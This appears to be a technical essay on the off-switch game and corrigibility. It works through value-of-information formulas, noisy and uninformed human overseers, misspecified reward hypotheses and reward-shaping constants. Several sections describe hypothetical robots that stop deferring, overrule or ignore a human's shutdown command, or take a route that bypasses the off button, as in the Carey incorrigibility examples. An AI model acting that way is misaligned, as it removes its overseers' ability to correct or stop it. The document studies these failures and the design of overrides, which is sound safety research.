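This is the formula for the value of information (VOI) with two policies. Harriet only says yes or no, but that is enough for the robot to choose between them.

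It helps to split the robot's belief into its good and bad parts:

P = Pr(U_a > 0) × E[U_a | U_a > 0]

N = Pr(U_a < 0) × E[−U_a | U_a < 0]

The average value of acting at once is P − N. Proposing and waiting is worth P, because the human stops everything in the bad part. If P is at least N, the robot's best direct option is to act, and waiting improves on it by N, the losses she prevents. If P is smaller, its best direct option is to switch itself off, and waiting improves on that by P, the gains she lets through. Either way,

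Δ = min(P, N)

For the hotel, P is 18 and N is 8, which gives the same Δ of 8 as before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, with a rational human, Δ is never negative, and that it is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to U_a being above zero and some to its being below zero. The converse follows from the formula for Δ, because if the robot gives no probability to one of these cases, P or N is zero and so is Δ.

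The theorem's case with no incentive to defer is policy-invariant ambiguity with two options. Acting is optimal under every hypothesis if U_a is certainly not negative, and switching off is optimal under every hypothesis if U_a is certainly not positive. The robot may have no idea how large U_a is, but it knows the sign, which is enough to choose between two options.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* simplifies the model by merging all values of U_a that have the same sign into one branch of the game. This works because multiplying the payoffs by a positive factor never changes how anyone should play. When the human doesn't err, Δ depends on only three numbers from the robot's belief: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, and its average value if it is bad.

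### Sign and spread

A robot whose belief covers a wider range of values is not always more willing to defer, although people often summarise the off-switch result by saying that a more uncertain robot is. The table below compares Russell's hotel with three other uniform beliefs, including Neth's, which runs from −10 to 90.

| U_a is equally likely to be anything from | Width | Best direct option | Propose and wait | Δ |
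|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 100 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 100 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 90 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| −2 to 4 | 6 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

A robot that knows only that the value is between 10 and 90 gains nothing by asking, while one that has narrowed it to between −2 and 4 can gain, even though its range is less than a tenth as wide. Δ can also differ a lot between two ranges of equal width. Moving the hotel's range up by 30 cuts Δ from 8 to 0.5, and moving it up by another 10 cuts it to zero.

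For a uniform belief from −l to h, with l and h both positive, the incentive is

Δ = min(l, h)² / (2(l + h))

Robbie's incentive to ask, Δ, rises the further his belief extends past zero on its shorter side, but falls when the longer side widens. If the hotel might be worth as much as 120 to Harriet instead of 60, Robbie is more uncertain about its value, but Δ falls from 8 to 5 because the bookings she would stop are a smaller share of the possibilities.

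Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do report that Δ grows with the robot's uncertainty. Their plots show it rising with the standard deviation of the belief, and falling as the expected value of the action moves away from zero in either direction. The plots are correct, but they are for Gaussian beliefs. A bell curve never quite reaches zero height, so a robot with a Gaussian belief always gives some probability to each sign, and stretching the curve always pushes more of it across. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope is

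dΔ/dσ = exp(−μ²/2σ²) / √(2π)

which is positive for every μ.

Under the uniform belief from 10 to 90, Δ is zero. Under a Gaussian with the same mean, 50, and the same standard deviation, about 23, Δ is about 0.12, all of it from the 1.5 percent of the distribution that lies below zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* objects that normally distributed beliefs are often not a natural assumption, and here that assumption produces the whole incentive. Widening the robot's belief strengthens its incentive to defer only if the wider belief extends below zero.

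Under the Gaussian model, Δ is never exactly zero, but it can be extremely small. A defender of the hopeful argument could call this the better model, because a sensible robot never rules anything out completely. If a robot's preferred policy is suboptimal with probability ε, and loses at most M in return when it is, then VOI is at most εM. With a Gaussian belief centred on 50 and a standard deviation of 5, Δ is less than a trillionth.

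The reply is stronger when M is large. Suppose Robbie is 99.9 percent sure that the hotel is worth 50 to Harriet, but thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it is worth −10,000 to her. Then asking is worth 10 to him. This is a good reason for a machine to check before it does something drastic. But the value of asking comes from a small probability that the action is wrong, which is decision-relevant ambiguity. The doubt about whether a coffee is worth 10 or 20 adds nothing to Robbie's reasons for asking about the route, because his regret is zero in both cases. And if he models Harriet correctly and watches her for long enough, ε goes to zero in that environment. If returns are bounded, the value of asking also goes to zero.

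### Indifference and the cost of asking

When Δ is zero, the robot has no reason to refuse to ask. Acting at once and proposing first have the same expected value, so a rational agent may do either. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about Good's theorem, where it remains permissible to make a free observation that has no bearing on the decision. In the belief from 10 to 90, Robbie expects 50 whether he books the hotel at once or proposes it and waits for Harriet's certain approval. A designer could program him to ask whenever there is a tie, and this would not lower his expected value. But then he would be asking because of the tie-breaking rule, and he would do the same if he knew R exactly.

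Any cost of asking breaks the tie the other way. If a question costs c, the robot should ask when Δ is greater than c and act when it is smaller, so with Δ at zero even a tiny cost leads it to act. Harriet's attention is an obvious cost. Delay is another, and the discount factor already puts a price on it. If waiting for an answer takes one step and γ is 0.9, proposing is worth only nine-tenths of what it was:

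| U_a is equally likely to be anything from | Best direct option | Propose and wait one step | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 16.2 | Ask |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 36.45 | Act |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 45 | Act |
| −2 to 4 | 1 | 1.2 | Ask |

The narrowest belief in the table still justifies a question, while two much wider ones don't.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a supervised machine that loses reward when it asks a question. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way. The robot doesn't know the operator's reward function. With probability b, she is of a type for whom going ahead would be worth −840 on average. With the other type, asking brings no benefit. Asking lowers the reward by 100. If she would respond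 by stopping the grasp whenever it is bad for her, the robot should ask when b × 840 is more than 100, or when b is above about 12 percent. When b is zero, the robot is sure that the operator would have no reason to stop it, so asking would only lose 100.

Asking can also be worthless in this model because the robot can predict the reply. The operator can't see the bracket. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, and values the grasp at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects going ahead to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she infers nothing from the robot's choice to ask, she will let it proceed. The robot can foresee this, so it avoids the penalty of 100 for asking and pulls down the shelf. If both of them understand a question as a warning, she stops the grasp, so the robot has a reason to ask. The robot is equally uncertain about her rewards in both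 cases, but her answer can change what happens only in the second.

Making an action harder can also help the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending their game so that disabling the off switch takes the robot some effort. A robot with Δ at zero would then leave the switch alone, since disabling it would take effort and gain nothing. But a robot that knew Harriet's reward function exactly, and trusted her to use the switch well, would leave it alone for the same reason.

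## What a correction tells a learner whose hypotheses all agree

Robbie is sure that the hotel is worth between 10 and 90 to Harriet. He still proposes the booking instead of just making it, perhaps because his designer told him to ask whenever asking has no downside, and Harriet reaches for the off switch. What should he infer from that?

If Robbie models her as perfectly rational, he can't use Bayes' rule to learn from the press. She would never stop a booking worth at least 10 to her, so the press has probability zero under every hypothesis, and the rule would require dividing zero by zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* has the same gap. The robot in that model must hold some belief after every message the human could send, but Bayes' rule determines that belief only for messages that some type of human would send. After any other message, any belief is allowed. Being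 able to choose a belief doesn't help Robbie, because booking beats stopping under any belief confined to values between 10 and 90.

So he can learn from the press only if he considered it possible beforehand. He could allow that Harriet might press by mistake, that she might know something about the trip that he doesn't, or that his whole list of reward functions might be wrong. He would respond to the press very differently in each case.

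### A slip

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model slips with a noisily rational human, who sometimes makes the wrong decision but mostly when little is at stake. She lets the action go ahead with probability

P(allow | U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU_a))

where β is the inverse temperature, as before. (They write the formula with the reciprocal, so a high β in their plots means more mistakes. At β = 1 the two conventions agree.)

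Suppose Robbie thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 to Harriet, and β is 1. He proposes it and she presses the switch.

| Value of the action | Belief before | Chance that she presses | Belief after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 26.9% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.8% | 6.3% |

After the press, Robbie puts about 94 percent probability on the lower value, and his estimate of the action's value has dropped from 2.5 to 1.19. That is still better than the 0 he gets from switching off, so he would act if he still could. More presses would push the estimate toward 1 but never below it.

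He would also have preferred not to propose the action in the first place. Acting at once was worth 2.5 to him, while proposing and waiting was worth

½ × 0.731 × 1 + ½ × 0.982 × 4 ≈ 2.33

so Δ is about −0.17. With a perfectly rational human, Δ would have been exactly zero, since learning which hypothesis is true has no value when they all have the same best policy. But Harriet does more than inform Robbie when she presses the switch. She also stops him, and under both of his hypotheses that costs her something.

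For any belief with a positive average, Δ splits into two parts:

Δ = Cov(allow, U_a) − E[U_a] × Pr(press)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the Gaussian version. The subtracted term is what Robbie would lose if the switch were triggered at random. The covariance measures how much Harriet improves on random switching by being more likely to let good actions through than bad ones. In the example, the covariance is 0.19 and the subtracted term is 0.36. If every possible value of the action is positive, the covariance can never exceed the subtracted term, because each press loses something of value.

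Corollary 1 in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper states that if a robot is certain of U_a, proposing the action and waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational. The argument depends only on the sign of U_a, so it also applies to a robot that is certain the action is good but has no information about how good it is. The driverless car with a toddler on board is close to this position, though the paper notes that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning and that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

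Neth uses a simpler kind of error. With a small probability ε, whatever the stakes, the human's answer is the opposite of what she wants. The robot may have misheard her over a noisy channel, or she may be lying, or deceiving herself about what she likes. With P and N again standing for the good and bad parts of the robot's belief, deferring is worth P when she gets it right and −N when she gets it wrong, so

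Δ = min(P, N) − ε(P + N)

and the robot stops deferring once ε exceeds min(P, N)/(P + N). For the beliefs in the previous section, this gives:

| U_a is equally likely to be anything from | Δ if she never errs | Error rate that ends deference |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 30.8% |
| −2 to 4 | 0.33 | 20% |
| −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 10 to 90 | 0 | Any above zero |

In the −10 to 90 case, which is Neth's own, the robot is 90 percent sure Harriet wants the hotel, and it will book without asking if it thinks she gives the wrong answer one time in fifty. In the 10 to 90 case, where all the hypotheses agree, it will book without asking even if it thinks she gives the wrong answer only one time in a million.

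Neth also separates deferring from learning. With an error rate of 2 percent on the −10 to 90 belief, deferring is worth 39.68 and booking at once is worth 40. Hearing Harriet's answer and then deciding is also worth 40, because Robbie would book whatever she said. He therefore has no objection to hearing her answer as long as he doesn't have to follow it, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

Neth accepts that if Robbie's prior is reasonable and gives him good reason to think she wants the hotel, her "no" is probably a mistake and he is right to ignore it. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. Neth borrows Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough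 in the plan and slightly doubtful of our answers, it won't ask us.

In the signalling-game analysis, the human sends the robot a set of her preferences, with random noise in all her choices, and the robot fits a model of her utility to them before it decides what to do. A robot that is certain of her utility won't defer to a human whose choices are noisy, even if the robot is wrong. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If sending messages carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational human.

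The kind of error matters too. The same analysis considers a human who errs only when two options are so close that she can't tell them apart. A robot that knows her utility then loses by deferring only in near-ties. If Harriet could overlook differences of up to 5 and nothing larger, she would never stop a hotel worth at least 10 by mistake, and Robbie's Δ would go back to zero. Δ is negative in the example only because she is assumed to have some chance of erring however much is at stake.

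Robbie can also mistake a choice for a slip when the person can't compare her options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who has to choose between such options and may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can rank everything will treat this inconsistency as noise and discount her choices accordingly.

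### Something the human knows

Now suppose Robbie knows Harriet's reward function exactly. The room is worth 50 to her if her conference goes ahead and −100 if the organisers have cancelled it. Robbie puts the chance of cancellation at 10 percent, but Harriet has read her email and knows whether the conference is going ahead.

Booking at once is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35. Proposing and waiting is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, so Δ is 10, even though Robbie is certain what Harriet wants. If she presses the switch, he should stop, because even if she gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time, a press raises the probability of cancellation from 10 to about 92 percent, and booking would then be worth −87.5.

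So a robot can be unsure of U_a simply because it lacks facts about the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn in a footnote that a robot missing a key piece of information could choose a course of action that the human knows to be disastrous. This is a good reason to keep an off switch, but it has nothing to do with reward ambiguity. If Robbie were also unsure whether to double all of Harriet's rewards, he would still ask about the hotel, and for the same reason.

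Robbie could also lose this reason to defer. If he could read Harriet's email, he would not need to ask her. *The Off-Switch Game* raised the possibility of other sources of information, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this that deference is "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration".

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that also has private information. The human and the robot each receive an observation that the other can't see. They share a payoff that depends on the true state of the world, and both know the payoff function. The robot has the same three options as before.

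In the paper's main example, a robot writes code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the robot knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (her computer crashes) |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human can base her decision only on her own version. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The average payoff is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the robot runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code. So the best plan has the robot sometimes bypass a perfectly rational human, because on version 1.0 she would stop code that would have worked. This happens because she can't see the code, not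 because she makes a mistake or her reward function is in doubt.

If the robot has no useful information that the human lacks, some optimal plan has it always wait. If the human has no useful information that the robot lacks, some optimal plan has it never wait. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues find examples where the robot defers less when the human knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the robot waits with only one of its two types of code. Taking information away from the robot, or giving it a limited way to send her messages, can also make it wait less.

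This happens because a robot that waits only some of the time conveys information by waiting. In the file example, the human can infer from being asked that the code is for version 2.0. New information makes new joint plans possible, and the best of these may involve more or less waiting. An override that always works has a drawback in such a game, since it rules out the plan worth 7/4. Garber and colleagues nevertheless advise against assuming that the highest payoff is always the best outcome, because the payoff function may leave out some of what people care about.

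### A reward function the robot never considered

Perhaps Harriet pressed the switch because the hotel is next to a nightclub and she is a light sleeper. If none of the reward functions Robbie considers mention noise, he can't reach this explanation however often she presses. He has to attribute the press to a mistake, or to some fact about the world that he did allow for.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study this problem with a human who gives orders and a robot that decides whether to follow them. The robot infers her preferences from the orders and then does what it thinks is best for her. If its model is correct, this never leaves her worse off than blind obedience would. They prove that the optimal robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational, and that otherwise it serves her better than a blindly obedient robot by overruling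 some of her mistakes.

They also prove that such a robot never follows an order that isn't best under any of its hypotheses. In their example, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and an action's value is a weighted sum of its features. Whatever the weights are, the middle action is worth 0, and one of the others is worth more unless all three tie. A robot that chooses by its estimate of the weights therefore never has a reason to prefer the middle action, even if the human orders it every time. "Switch off" is such an order for Robbie when he is certain that the hotel is worth at least 10.

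Milli and colleagues then simulate robots with the wrong list of features. A robot that lacks some of the features the human cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than if it had simply obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it would with the correct list, but loses nothing in the long run. Milli and colleagues recommend erring toward the more complex model. In the hotel example, the designer should add features for noise, smells, the view and anything else that could make Harriet refuse. This helps because the hypotheses then no longer all agree. Once "switch off" is best under some of them, the ambiguity affects the decision, and Robbie has a reason of his own to ask.

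A robot might also detect that its hypotheses are failing. In Milli and colleagues' work, the robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally while it checks how well its model accounts for them. If the model fails to account for too many of them, the robot keeps obeying. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that a person can push. In one case, the person pushes the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's hypotheses don't include distance from the table. The robot infers β along with the reward function. If the push is unlikely under every hypothesis, the estimate of β falls, and the robot treats this as a sign that it doesn't understand what the person wants.

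Robbie could do the same. Suppose he gives even odds to β = 1 and to β = 0, where Harriet presses at random, and he still thinks the action is worth 1 or 4. After five presses in a row, he is about 98 percent sure that β is 0. Taken literally, this means that Harriet's presses are meaningless, which is a reason to ignore her, but he could also treat it as a measure of his own confusion, which is a reason to stop. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the designer has to choose the interpretation beforehand. Bobu and colleagues admit that their method can also fail in the other direction, when the robot explains the person's input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis and attributes the rest to noise. They expect this to happen more often with richer sets of hypotheses, which somewhat weakens the advice to add features.

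### An override that the robot sees no use for

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example that closely matches policy-invariant ambiguity, except that the robot's hypotheses are wrong. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for an assistance game.) The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

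The faulty robot is very uncertain about the reward, but it ranks the risky action above the safe one whether θ is 0 or 1, so no order can change its choice. It takes the risky action even when told to shut down, and loses 50 whenever θ is 1. This happens 5 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the robot, whatever orders she gives.

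Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told. The human orders the safe action and then orders the robot to shut down, which matters only if the robot is faulty and has disobeyed. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

The faulty robot would never have chosen this override, because it estimates that a shutdown can only lose reward, and its model gives zero probability to a sign error, the event that makes the override valuable. Designers can see a use for the override because they can doubt things that the robot doesn't. Suppose Robbie thinks the action is worth 1 or 4, but his designer sees a 10 percent chance that it is really worth −50. A rule that makes Robbie wait for Harriet lowers the expected payoff by 0.17 according to his estimates, but raises it from −2.75 to about 2.1 according to the designer's.

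It would be better to give Robbie the designer's doubts and let the robot work out what to do, if that were possible. But Carey thinks this would take a robot that is uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers would have to use approximations, any of which could contain the next bug. Carey also shows how an error could get past the check that Milli and colleagues propose. A robot that can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one would predict the human's orders perfectly but keep doing the wrong thing, so it would never shut down if shutting down were the better action.

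Simply widening Robbie's belief also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerated uncertainty does more damage when the robot has more options.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this conditional obedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey does. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience in the meantime. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) note a harder part of the problem, which is that an inaccurate prior undermines the human's ability to correct important errors. A robot can reasonably overrule a toddler, but a robot with a wrong prior would judge its designer to be similarly unreliable.

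A hard-coded override is not a complete answer, because a robot that has no use for it may still have a reason to avoid it. In another of Carey's games, the faulty robot takes a route that bypasses the button. A large reward for shutting down would make a working robot shut down too, so the human would gain nothing. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing is more promising, but its behavior then depends on small incentives. It won't bypass the button if doing so slightly reduces its reward, but it will if doing so slightly increases it, say because it can use the button's hardware for something else. Carey would like a small module, simple enough to verify, that can override everything else, and a robot with a slight incentive to keep the module even if its reward function or prior is wrong. He leaves open how to build such a system.

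Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. A robot with this priority would stop when Harriet told it to, however good the hotel looked under all its hypotheses. It would not need to be uncertain about her reward function to do so, and no amount of uncertainty could replace the priority.

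## How an off switch turns a harmless constant into a decisive one

Two reward functions can make the same actions optimal while a robot is running, but differ in whether running is better than being switched off. Which of them is correct therefore affects what the robot should do only once it has an off switch.

### A constant that no choice of task reveals

Suppose Harriet steers Robbie by remote control. At every step she can have him work or stand idle, and she always has him work. He has no off switch, so this goes on forever. His motor hums whether he is working or not, and he considers two reward functions for her. Under the first, the hum doesn't bother her, so working earns a reward of 1 per step and idling earns 0. Under the second, the hum lowers her reward by 2 per step, so working earns −1 and idling earns −2.

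Because the task never ends, the hum amounts to potential shaping. The potential that adds a constant c to every step is the same in every state:

Φ = −c/(1 − γ)

Shaping with this potential adds γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c to the reward at each step. An appendix to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* mentions this special case. For the hum, c is −2, so with γ = 0.9 the potential is 20 and every policy's return falls by 20.

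| | Hum costs nothing | Hum costs 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Work forever | 10 | −10 |
| Idle forever | 0 | −20 |

Working scores 10 more than idling in both columns. Harriet's mistakes don't help Robbie tell the reward functions apart either, although they revealed the scale of her rewards in the left/right example. One idle step lowers her return by 1 under either reward function, so a Boltzmann-rational Harriet with β = 1 would have him work about 73 percent of the time in both cases. Comparing complete infinite runs wouldn't help, since Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons, like choices between lotteries, cannot determine a constant Φ.

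Robbie can therefore watch her forever without learning whether the hum bothers her. As long as he can only work or idle, the answer doesn't affect which he should choose.

### Adding an off state

Robbie now has an off state, in which the hum stops and the reward stays at 0 forever. Working forever is worth 10 or −10, and switching off is worth 0. If he thinks the two reward functions are equally likely, working has an average value of 0, the same as switching off. If he proposes to work and waits, Harriet lets him continue when the hum doesn't bother her and switches him off when it does. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so Δ is 5.

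Without the off state, the value of learning which reward function is true was zero. Harriet's preferences and Robbie's evidence about them are the same as before, and only the list of options is longer. (An off switch is just one of the changes to an environment that can have this effect.)

The constant doesn't always matter, even with an off switch. Working forever is worth (1 + c)/(1 − γ), so Robbie has a reason to ask only if he thinks c could be either above or below −1. If he were sure that the hum lowers Harriet's reward by no more than 0.5 per step, he would keep working without asking. But her past commands put no limit on c, so the range he considers comes entirely from his prior.

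A small constant added at each step can also produce a large total. With γ = 0.99, working forever is worth 100 or −100 under the same two reward functions, and Δ rises to 50.

This is the best case so far for the hopeful argument. IRL theory guarantees that the ambiguity remains even with unlimited data of a certain kind, and the ambiguity gives Robbie a reason to defer.

### Why potentials must be zero at the end

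Adding a constant changed Robbie's best policy once he could switch off, because a constant is potential shaping only if the task can't end.

As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, no step follows the end of an episode to cancel the potential of the last state, which would therefore stay in the total unless it is zero. After N steps, the telescoping sum leaves

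γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(s₀)

The first term depends on where and when the path ends. In the left/right example, the returns were 9 for left and 5 for right after two steps. Suppose the right path ends in a state with potential 5 and the left path in one with potential 0. This adds 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 to the right path's return, which makes right better than left by 0.05.

The hum has the same effect. Its total discounted penalty over N steps is 20 − 20 × 0.9ᴺ, which is 2 after one step, about 13 after ten, and 20 if Robbie never stops. The formula above gives these figures if the potential stays at 20 in the final state. Proper shaping would use a potential of 20 while Robbie is running and 0 once he is off. It would then penalize him 20 for entering the off state, so switching off would be worth −20 and working −10, and working would still be better by 10.

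The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of an episode is easy to miss. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the original proof covered only tasks that never end or that have a single absorbing state, and that later work extended the method to episodes of varying length. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a potential learned from data won't necessarily meet the requirement, so the designer has to impose it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps non-zero potentials at terminal states because they encourage exploration for longer. This can change the optimal policy, so the method corrects for it later in the procedure.

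### What the zero in the off-switch game leaves out

In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give switching off a value of 0 "without loss of generality". This is correct for the game itself, because only the difference in value between acting and switching off affects the robot's choice, and U_a can stand for that difference.

But the game starts from the robot's belief about U_a, and Harriet's commands can't supply one. Robbie can learn from them that working is better than idling by 1 per step, but not whether working is better than being off. To get from a learned reward function to U_a, somebody has to decide how that function's zero compares with the off state, and setting "off" to 0 assumes they already have.

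A designer could easily make this decision by accident when choosing one of Kang's anchors, an action whose reward is 0 by convention. If the designer anchors idling at 0, working pays 1 per step. Once "off" is also worth 0, Robbie is certain that he should keep working, and Δ is zero. If the designer anchors working at 0 instead, Robbie is indifferent between working forever and switching off. Neither convention contains any information about the hum, but the first one removes Robbie's only reason to ask about it. (The zero point can also matter without an off switch, if a robot plans for the worst case.)

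Designers can choose the value of a terminal state in ordinary reinforcement learning too. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends tuning it when maximising discounted reward leads to different behaviour from maximising total reward. The paper recommends lowering the value if rewards are positive, to keep the agent away from the terminal state, and raising it if they are negative, so that the agent finishes quickly. This is reasonable for a designer who knows what the agent is supposed to do, but Robbie is still trying to learn that.

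In that paper's set-up, a terminal state is worth V if it gives a reward of (1 − γ)V at every step after the end. Suppose Robbie beeps when he is off, and anyone who dislikes the hum dislikes the beeping equally. Under the second reward function, being off would then give Harriet a reward of −2 per step and be worth −20. Robbie should then keep working under both reward functions, because the constant affects the choice only if it stops when he is switched off.

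### The same gap in learning from comparisons

The closest published account of this problem, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), is about episode length. It examines the common assumption that people who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward raises both totals equally, so a learner can't infer the constant from the comparisons. But if episodes can end at different times, the constant can reverse the task's purpose. In the paper's example, an agent crossing a grid loses 1 for each step it takes to reach a goal. If it gained 1 per step instead, its best policy would be to avoid the goal. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, makes the same point about an agent that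 would rather stay in a maze than leave it.

Knox and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked people on Mechanical Turk to compare three-step clips from a delivery game. The game gave 50 points for reaching the destination, minus 50 for hitting a sheep and a small penalty for most moves. A learner that assumed people compare total rewards always did worse than random behaviour on the first batch of data. The researchers then added pairs in which the clips ended at different times, and padded the shorter clips with steps worth 0. These pairs could show whether an extra move was good or bad. But the padding has the same gap as the off-switch game, because it relies on the assumption that the time after the end is worth 0 to people.

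A year later, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. A learner that wrongly assumes people compare total rewards then learns an approximation of the advantage function and treats it as a reward function. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, so this mistake anchors the reward for working at 0. The learner still recovers the correct optimal policies if it gets the advantages exactly right, but small errors can make the agent prefer to stop or to go on forever. With no discounting, the agent will never stop if it can earn a positive total by going round in a loop, and will always stop if every loop loses reward.

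The researchers compared this method with choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop predicted which did better in 73 of them. Adding steps worth 0 after the end reduced the errors but didn't remove them, and the paper warns that an "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination is frequently introduced".

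The paper also discusses language models. The developers of ChatGPT and Sparrow treated each reply as a separate one-step task, where adding a constant to the reward makes no difference. If a developer added up the same learned rewards over a whole conversation, an arbitrary constant could affect whether the model tried to prolong the conversation.

Neither paper presents the hidden constant as a reason for a robot to defer. That conclusion and the value of 5 for Δ are inferences from the shaping formula and the off-switch game's definition of Δ.

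### How long the deference lasts

Robbie's reason to defer disappears once he has the right kind of evidence. Comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length, with Boltzmann noise, are evidence of this kind, since they reveal the reward of every possible step. To prove this (their Theorem 3.8), Skalse and colleagues compare a single step with an empty fragment, which contains no steps and has a return of 0. If Harriet prefers the step with probability p, its reward is

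R = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p))

With β = 1, her answers would differ as follows:

| How often Harriet prefers | Hum costs nothing | Hum costs 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| One step of work to one step of idling | 73% | 73% |
| One step of work to nothing | 73% | 27% |
| One step of idling to nothing | 50% | 12% |
| Two steps of work to one | 71% | 29% |

Only the first comparison has fragments of equal length, and it is the only one that can't reveal the hum.

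Skalse and colleagues caution that the theorem relies heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Robbie needs much less than the theorem provides, because he only needs to know whether working is better than nothing. Their Theorem 3.10 implies that noiseless comparisons also reveal this, because they always show whether a reward is above or below zero, even though they may not determine its size.

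A more serious problem is that people may not compare total rewards. In the delivery experiment, Knox and colleagues tested a regret model and a total-reward model on 1,812 human comparisons. The regret model had a prediction error of 0.573, against 0.620 for total reward and 0.693 for guessing. If Harriet judges by regret and thinks of Robbie as a machine that can't be switched off, one step of work and an empty fragment both have zero regret. She would choose between them at random under both reward functions, so her choices wouldn't reveal the hum. To reveal it, the question has to present switching off as a real option.

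An off switch does that. In the off-switch game, a noisily rational human lets an action go ahead with a probability given by the formula in Theorem 3.8, with U_a in place of R. If Harriet is perfectly rational, Robbie learns from her first decision whether the hum bothers her enough to switch him off. If she lets him continue, Δ drops from 5 to 0. If she stops him, he would switch himself off without asking if somebody turned him on again.

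Robbie stops asking almost as soon when Harriet is much less reliable. With β = 0.1 she gives the wrong answer 27 percent of the time, and Δ starts at 2.3. After she has let Robbie continue once, Δ is exactly zero. Her second answer would be no more reliable than her first, so if she pressed the switch, he would be back at even odds, where stopping is no better than working. After she has let him continue twice, Δ is about −1.5, and he works without asking.

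The only reason human behaviour couldn't reveal the constant was that Harriet had never had to choose between letting Robbie run and stopping him. When Robbie defers, he gives her that choice, and once she has made it, he has no reason to defer again.

If Robbie considers a range of constants, he may need to ask Harriet more than once. Suppose he thinks c is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 1, since Harriet might also enjoy his company. Δ is again 5. If she lets him continue, he learns that c is above −1, so his present work is worth doing. But if he later has only a less useful job, which gives 0.5 more reward than idling, doing it forever could be worth anything from −5 to 15. Δ is then about 0.6, so he should ask again. Each answer narrows the range, and if the constant never changes, he will eventually run out of jobs worth asking about.

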